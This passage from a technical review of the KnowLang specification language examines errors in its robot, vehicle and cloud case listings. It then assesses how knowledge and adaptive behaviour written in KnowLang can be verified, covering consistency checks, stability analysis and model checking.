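The same situation can also trigger `AIReduceCPUOverhead`, the policy that contains the operator for generating actions. The Reasoner uses it if transfers keep failing, for instance because the link to the other machine is broken. The policy's two fixed actions are slowing the application down and stopping it. Either could relieve the processor, but neither can achieve the policy's goal, because that goal requires a transfer. If the Reasoner measured success by the goal, it would record a failure even when the processor had recovered. A separate goal that required only a lower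 load would solve this.

Vassev publishes KnowLang goals for two of the thirteen self-* objectives and policies for one. His diagram of the cloud's goals includes others, so the full specification is probably larger than the published part.

### Errors in the printed specifications

In several places the printed code contradicts the surrounding prose or would not work as intended. The table lists the clearest examples.

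| Case | Printed specification | Effect if taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | `IsOperational` requires that the battery is not low and that the robot is "NOT NOT" damaged | Only a damaged robot counts as operational |
| Robots | `HasDebrisNearby` is true when the victim is less than 3 metres from the deployment area | The state has nothing to do with debris |
| Vehicles | `InSufficientBattery` contains only the comment "to specify" | This state has no meaning, and neither does its opposite, which Hinchey and Vassev define by negating it |
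| Vehicles | The goal `ArriveOnTime` starts from the end of the route | The goal applies only after the car has arrived |
| Vehicles | `ArriveOnTime` and `LowRouteTraffic` have the general concept Goal as their child | Every goal is a kind of `ArriveOnTime` |
| Clouds | `InLowTrafic` refers to a function `getDataTrafic`, but the function's name is `getDataTraffic` | The state refers to a function that doesn't exist |
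| Clouds | `ApplicationTransferred` is true only while the transfer is the last action performed | Closing the connection makes the state false again |

The two robot errors are most serious together, because all four mappings in the rescue policy require an operational robot. An undamaged robot would never protect anyone, and a damaged one would help a heavy victim only within 3 metres of the deployment area, when the rescue is nearly over.

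Some of these may be typesetting or copying errors. The extra "NOT" comes at the start of a new line of code, and Vassev and Hinchey's prose gives the correct definition, in which the robot must not be damaged. The misspelt function name could just as easily be such an error. The debris error is harder to attribute to typesetting, because the definition uses both the wrong concept and the wrong property, even though the robot has a separate property for its distance to debris. Likewise, `ArriveOnTime` should presumably start at the beginning of the route or somewhere along it, because a car at the end is already either on time or late, and no policy can change that.

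The transfer error is easy to miss because each line looks reasonable on its own. `ReduceCPUOverhead` moves the application and then closes the connection. The goal state requires the transfer to be the last action, so closing the connection makes it false. Unless the Reasoner checks between the two steps and the load has already fallen by then, it could treat a successful transfer as a failure and lower its belief in a policy that works.

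Changing a line or two would correct most of these errors, so they are not evidence that KnowLang cannot express what its designers intended. They do suggest that nobody ran the listings as printed, because the first trial would have revealed that the robot works only when damaged.

### What the cases are evidence for

Hinchey and Vassev concluded in 2023 that the same small set of structures can describe robots, traffic and computing, and the listings from the three cases support this despite their errors. The result is modest, since a language with concepts, Boolean expressions and actions can describe most things. The case papers don't compare KnowLang with an existing ontology language or with ordinary code. Such a comparison could make a stronger case for KnowLang, for example by measuring how long engineers take to write the same policy in each and how many mistakes they make.

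They also don't report running the specified systems on hardware or in simulation. Vassev's 2018 test with the flat tyre used a different vehicle example. A useful experiment on the rescue policy would compare how many victims are saved in the same set of arenas by robots with adaptive policies and by robots with fixed rules. In January 2015 Vassev listed a test bed for trying out self-* objectives in simulation as future work, and Hinchey and Vassev still listed a test bed as future work in 2023.

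ASCENS ran experiments in all three domains, but they provide little evidence about KnowLang. Wirsing's 2013 report describes a rescue scenario in ARGoS, a simulator for robot swarms, as well as a traffic simulator and a working science cloud platform. He says KnowLang was used to specify knowledge bases for the cases, but he lists other tools for modelling, programming and deploying them, including SCEL, the project's language for programming ensembles, and the reasoning engine for POEM, another ASCENS language for knowledge and reasoning. By then the team had finished KnowLang's text editor and grammar compiler but had only started on the Reasoner. Wirsing expected KnowLang to replace POEM in the case studies once its tools were ready.

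Another ASCENS team had already considered using KnowLang to describe software components in a catalogue, which a running system could search for a replacement when a service disappeared. In *Second Report on WP8*, Hölzl, Belzner and colleagues (2012) judged both KnowLang and POEM suitable, but chose POEM. Their reasons mostly concerned its interpreter, Iliad, which had a theorem prover suited to large bodies of knowledge. KnowLang's tools were still in development, and Hölzl and colleagues had built Iliad within their own part of the project, so their choice reflects the available tools more than the quality of the languages.

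The project's reviewers asked the team to complete KnowLang's editors and compilers and to clarify how the language related to SCEL and POEM. They also wanted programmers from outside ASCENS to evaluate the project's methods and tools. Wirsing responded to this last request with two summer-school courses. One group of students used SCEL for a vehicle example, and the other used POEM for foraging robots. Both groups completed their assignments, but neither course tested whether a newcomer could write a policy in KnowLang.

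## Whether knowledge written in KnowLang can be verified

Engineers who claim to have verified a KnowLang specification could mean any of three things:

- the knowledge is consistent, so no statement in it contradicts another;
- the knowledge is true, so the robots, routes and victims are as it describes them;
- the running system behaves safely when it acts on that knowledge.

The rescue listing shows that knowledge can be consistent but false, and that even true knowledge does not guarantee correct behavior. The listing counts only damaged robots as operational. This definition is consistent, because a damaged robot with a charged battery satisfies it, but it is false, and a swarm that relied on it would leave people under radiation. Even with a corrected definition, the robots could still drop a victim if the lifting routine had a bug.

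### What Vassev and Hinchey set out to verify

In 2011 Vassev and colleagues wanted KnowLang to include mechanisms to verify the consistency "and eventually the correctness" of knowledge. They didn't define correctness, and "eventually" could mean "later" or "possibly". To check consistency, they planned to translate the ontologies into description logic and use its established inference procedures. Constraints would then expose contradictions.

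A constraint could have caught the rescue error. Suppose an engineer adds the rule that an operational robot must not be damaged. The printed definition requires an operational robot to be damaged, so together they imply that no robot can be operational. A program can detect this without any other information about robots. The constraint helps because the engineer has to state the same intention twice. If the engineer makes the same mistake both times, the knowledge is false but a consistency check won't reveal it.

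Vassev discussed safety at more length in *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He agreed that no system can be 100% safe and said that formal methods complement testing rather than replace it. Engineers can make mistakes when they translate a safety requirement into logic, and a proof based on the wrong requirement is of little use. His intuition was that formal verification, better requirements and better test cases might together give "up to 99%" safety, but he didn't specify a unit. If the unit were trips, a car that was 99% safe and made two trips a day would have an accident about every 50 days.

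Muehlhauser asked what engineers could prove about a self-driving car to be more confident that it would never injure a pedestrian. Vassev proposed listing the critical situations near pedestrians and specifying a behaviour for each, such as slowing to 20 mph near a school or turning off the engine if the brakes fail. An engineer might well prove that the car always turns off its engine when the brakes fail, but this would not show that the car stops in time, because it would keep rolling. The proof would also not cover hazards left off the list.

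Vassev (2016) argued in *Safe artificial intelligence and formal methods* that formal methods can help make AI safer and more reliable. By 2018, he and Hinchey had a more specific proposal for KnowLang, based on the mathematics of stability.

### Checking a policy against its situation

KnowLang does allow some useful checks before a system runs. One is the rule that a policy's goal must depart from the triggering situation's state, which Hinchey and Vassev call relatively easy to check. They don't say whether any KnowLang tool does so. An engineer can do it by hand for `ReduceRouteTraffic`, the vehicle policy for getting out of heavy traffic:

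| | In the policy | In the triggering situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Its goal departs from `InHighTraffic` | `InHighTraffic` | Match |
| Actions | `TakeAlternativeRoad`, `RecomputeRoads` | `TakeAlternativeRoad` | `RecomputeRoads` is missing |

The policy passes the goal-situation check. A second check, that every action in the policy also appears in the situation (A<sub>π</sub> ⊆ A<sub>si</sub>), would reveal the missing action. Hinchey and Vassev don't propose this check, and it would be appropriate only if they intended the situation's list of actions to be exhaustive.

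The cloud policy for an overloaded processor also passes the goal-situation check. For the rescue policy, Vassev and Hinchey print the goal but not the situation `VictimNeedsHelp`, so a reader can't compare the two. The check would also flag the goal `ArriveOnTime`, which starts at the end of the route, once an engineer attached it to a situation earlier in the journey.

Requiring the same state is probably too strict. Suppose a situation holds when a car is in heavy traffic and has a low battery. A policy whose goal departs from `InHighTraffic` could apply, because the car is in heavy traffic, even though the two expressions differ. A better rule would require the situation's state to imply the goal's departing state. Programs called satisfiability solvers can test this for Boolean expressions by searching for a case in which the situation's state is true and the goal's departing state is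 false.

The same kind of solver could find situations that a policy's conditions don't cover, such as a heavy victim on clear ground, for which the rescue policy specifies no action.

All of these checks compare one part of the specification with another, so they cannot establish that taking an alternative road gets a car out of traffic. Engineers could give the action a postcondition that the car is out of traffic and check that this implies the goal, but the postcondition might itself be false in the real world.

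### Adaptive Behavior Verification

To verify the running system's behaviour, Vassev and Hinchey rely on a method called Adaptive Behavior Verification, which they and four co-authors outlined in *Verification of adaptive systems* (Pullum, Cui et al., 2012). The six considered existing methods inadequate because adaptive systems are nondeterministic, meaning the same starting point can lead to different behaviour, and have extremely large numbers of possible states.

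A system described by 20 independent true-or-false statements can be in about a million states, which a computer can search easily. With 100 statements, the number is about 10³⁰. This growth, called state explosion, is the main obstacle to model checking, which automatically checks whether a property holds in every reachable state of a model.

As Vassev and Hinchey described it in 2018, the method has five parts:

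1. Stability analysis divides the model into stable and unstable components. Engineers verify the stable ones with traditional methods such as model checking.
2. State-space reduction removes states from the unstable components while trying to keep everything that matters to their behaviour.
3. Simulations on high-performance computers run the reduced components under many conditions and produce statistical evidence about them.
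4. Compositional verification combines the results for the separate components. It uses invariants, which are conditions that should always hold, to approximate the safe states of each component and the interactions between them.
5. Operational monitors watch the deployed system and act to correct undesired unstable behaviour.

The third step needs powerful computers because ruling out rare failures takes many runs. If a component fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% when n exceeds about 3/p. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand at that level takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. The result applies only to conditions like those in the simulator.

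The division in the first step equates "stable" with "deterministic" and "unstable" with "nondeterministic", which is doubtful. A pencil balanced on its point obeys deterministic laws but is unstable, while a thermostat in a draughty room faces random disturbances and still keeps the temperature near its target. Model checkers routinely handle nondeterminism by following every branch, but they can't check a possibility that nobody put in the model. Vassev conflates the two when he writes that nondeterminism leads to unforeseen behaviour, which "cannot be model-checked". A robot that may choose any of three listed actions is nondeterministic, even though its designers have foreseen all three.

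### Stability and the abandoned victim

Vassev and Hinchey take their definition of stability from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published it in 1892. It concerns an equilibrium, f<sub>e</sub>, and the system's behaviour over time, f(t). The equilibrium is stable if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if ‖f(t₀) − f<sub>e</sub>‖ < δ, then ‖f(t) − f<sub>e</sub>‖ < ε for all t ≥ t₀.

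The bars denote distance. For any distance ε that an engineer wants the system to stay within from the equilibrium, there must be a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, in addition, a system that starts close enough to it converges to it. A pendulum hanging at rest is stable even without friction, because a small push only makes it swing slightly. Friction makes it asymptotically stable, because the swinging dies away.

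For physical systems, engineers can often test this with a linear approximation near the equilibrium. Suppose a car's distance x from the centre of its lane changes at the rate ax. Over two seconds, a 10 cm error shrinks to about 3.7 cm if a is −0.5 per second, but grows to about 27 cm if a is +0.5. With several variables, the number a becomes a matrix, and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts.

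KnowLang states are Boolean expressions rather than distances, so Vassev and Hinchey had to decide what would count as an equilibrium. They chose the departing states of goals, the arriving states of goals, and the policies that handle situations, together with the situations themselves. Each goal then has an area of asymptotic stability:

λ = ⟨ϖ<sub>g</sub>, Θ<sub>π</sub>, Θ<sub>Si</sub>⟩

Here ϖ<sub>g</sub> is the zone formed by the goal's states, Θ<sub>π</sub> contains the zones formed by the policies that serve the goal, and Θ<sub>Si</sub> contains the zones formed by the situations that trigger these policies. All the areas together make up a space, Λ. A system is stable if its behaviour starts in Λ and always stays in or near it.

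Vassev and Hinchey say they have not determined ε, δ or the corresponding distance for asymptotic stability. They also have not worked out how to trace the path from a goal's departing state to its arriving state. They propose breaking each state into its smallest true-or-false parts and finding which parts can change without changing whether the whole state is true. For example, "the victim is behind a wall or outside the zone" stays true if the wall falls after the victim has left the zone.

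Counting those parts would give a distance, but not a very useful one. Suppose the distance from Λ is the number of statements that would have to change to bring the system back inside, which is always a whole number. Lyapunov's condition has to hold for every ε, including ½, and the only whole-number distance below ½ is zero. The system would therefore be stable exactly when it never left Λ after starting there. This is an ordinary invariant of the kind that model checkers already test, and it makes no allowance for states that are merely close to Λ. Numerical properties such as processor load would allow a tolerance, but someone would have to decide how many percentage points of load equal a metre of distance.

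A more serious problem is that a failure can count as stable. The rescue goal is a transition from the state "under radiation" to the state "radiation safe", and Vassev and Hinchey treat both as points of stability. A robot that finds a victim and does nothing stays in the first state, so its distance from Λ is always zero and it satisfies the definition for every ε. It also counts as asymptotically stable, because it has already converged on a point in the stable space.

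Vassev and Hinchey include critical situations because the policies for them make the system's behaviour expected and, in their view, deterministic. The behaviour may then be predictable, but a robot can behave predictably and still abandon people. The operational monitors would not necessarily prevent this, because their task is to correct unstable behaviour, which this may not be.

One repair would be to count only arriving states as equilibria and require the system to reach them. Temporal logic, the usual language for properties in model checking, can express this directly:

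G (underRadiation → F radiationSafe)

G means "always" and F means "now or at some later time", so the formula requires that every victim under radiation eventually becomes safe. The idle robot fails this requirement. A rescue team would also want a time limit, because a rescue a year later would still satisfy the formula. In the 2014 interview Vassev described such "liveness" properties, which require that something good eventually happens, as hard to formalise. This formula is easy to write, but it is harder to prove for an arena where debris may block every route.

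### Beliefs and code that change after the check

A KnowLang system keeps learning after its engineers have checked it. In Vassev's flat-tyre simulation, feedback moved the lowest-ranked sequence of actions to first place. A proof that covered only the original first choice would not apply to the new one.

Engineers could avoid this by ignoring the probabilities and checking every option. Three actions have only six possible orders, and if a car is safe with all six, learning cannot make the policy unsafe by reordering them. However, a single dangerous order would make the whole policy fail the check, even if the system would rarely use it. The operator that generates new sequences adds many more cases to check, since ten actions allow 100,000 sequences of length five. The system may also change which situations trigger a policy, so the check would have to cover those changes too.

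As an alternative to complete proof, Vassev suggests probabilistic guarantees, which give the likelihood that a property holds. He told MIRI that they provide less confidence than deductive proofs but can cover properties that are too complex to prove. He suggested using each method where it works and combining the results. Learning also affects probabilistic guarantees. Suppose one order of actions prevents a collision in 99.9% of cases and another in 99%. If learning leads the system to switch from the first to the second, the collision rate rises tenfold and a 99.9% guarantee no longer holds, though a 99% guarantee still would.

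Operational monitors are the part of Adaptive Behavior Verification best suited to changes of this kind, because they keep working after deployment. *Adaptation to the Unforeseen* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2017) describes a related ability, in which a system compares the state of each component with performance standards and recognises abnormal patterns. But a monitor can only react to what it detects, so if a faulty sensor reports that a crosswalk is empty, a monitor that uses the same sensor will miss the error.

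Program code is a separate problem, since KnowLang only points to the routines that carry out its actions. A model checker could establish that a robot always calls `carryVictim` at the right moment without checking that the routine actually lifts the victim. Vassev's answer is testing. He told MIRI that engineers can generate test cases automatically from a formal specification, and referred to work he had co-authored on generating tests for prototype NASA missions written in ASSL. For `carryVictim`, a generator could take the lifting limit from the specification and produce trials just below, at and just above it. This would be a good use of KnowLang even without proofs, although tests can only sample what a routine does.

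### The state of the tools

In their 2015 swarm paper, Vassev and Hinchey listed the full implementation of KnowLang as future work, along with a test bed for verifying and validating autonomy requirements. In his 2018 paper, Vassev used an initial version of that test bed for the flat-tyre simulation.

The planned Test Bed for Adaptive Systems was much larger. Vassev described a virtual version spread over several machines, each running hundreds of simulated entities, each with its own Reasoner and knowledge base. A physical version would put the same software on small robots with GPS and plug-in sensors for conditions such as light, smoke and humidity. He said both versions were under development and reported results only from the command-line version.

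Lero gives a more favourable account on an undated web page. It reports that researchers used KnowLang to simulate self-adaptation and awareness for all three ASCENS cases and tested car-safety models in simulation. The page includes no set-ups, measurements or failure rates, so it is weak evidence for any particular safety claim. Lero also describes verifying adaptive systems through simulation as an expected impact of the work.

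The 2023 chapter by Hinchey and Vassev still lists the tools and test bed as future work and doesn't mention the earlier test bed by name. It also doesn't mention the automated stability analysis that Vassev and Hinchey planned in 2018.

### Ontology reasoners and model checkers

Engineers can check the consistency of an ontology using existing reasoners for OWL, the Web Ontology Language. These can find concepts that nothing could belong to and work out which concepts fall under which others. In the vehicle case, the printed code makes Goal a kind of `ArriveOnTime`. If the ontology also makes `ArriveOnTime` a kind of Goal, as the authors surely intended, a reasoner would conclude that the two are the same concept, and an engineer would probably notice the mistake. Translating KnowLang's ontologies into OWL would follow the 2011 plan fairly closely, though the policies and their probabilities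 would need separate treatment.

These checks work on concepts and rules that people have named and written down. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to a statement such as "the victim is under radiation". If a robot uses a network to recognise victims, engineers can check the rules that follow recognition, but they need other methods to check the recognition itself.

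For policies, the closest existing approach is the model checking of agent programs, which represent beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, much as KnowLang does. The model checker runs the program against every combination of inputs that the engineers allow and checks whether it ever makes a forbidden decision, such as sending a robot into a radiation zone recorded in its beliefs. Because the model checker examines the code that makes the decisions, engineers don't have to rely on a separate description that could differ from the code. They still need to test the motors and sensors.

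State explosion affects this approach too. Ten robots with eight states each have about a billion joint states, but checking each robot separately involves only 80 states, plus any needed to cover their interactions. Borda, Pasquale and colleagues (2018) sought this kind of reduction in *Compositional Verification of Self-Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, using Adaptive CSP, a language for modelling self-adaptive systems in modules. One of them was affiliated with Lero.

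KnowLang's formal definitions leave some questions open, such as what the system does when none of a policy's conditions match. Anyone translating KnowLang policies for a model checker would have to answer these questions first, and two engineers who answered them differently could get opposite results from the same specification.
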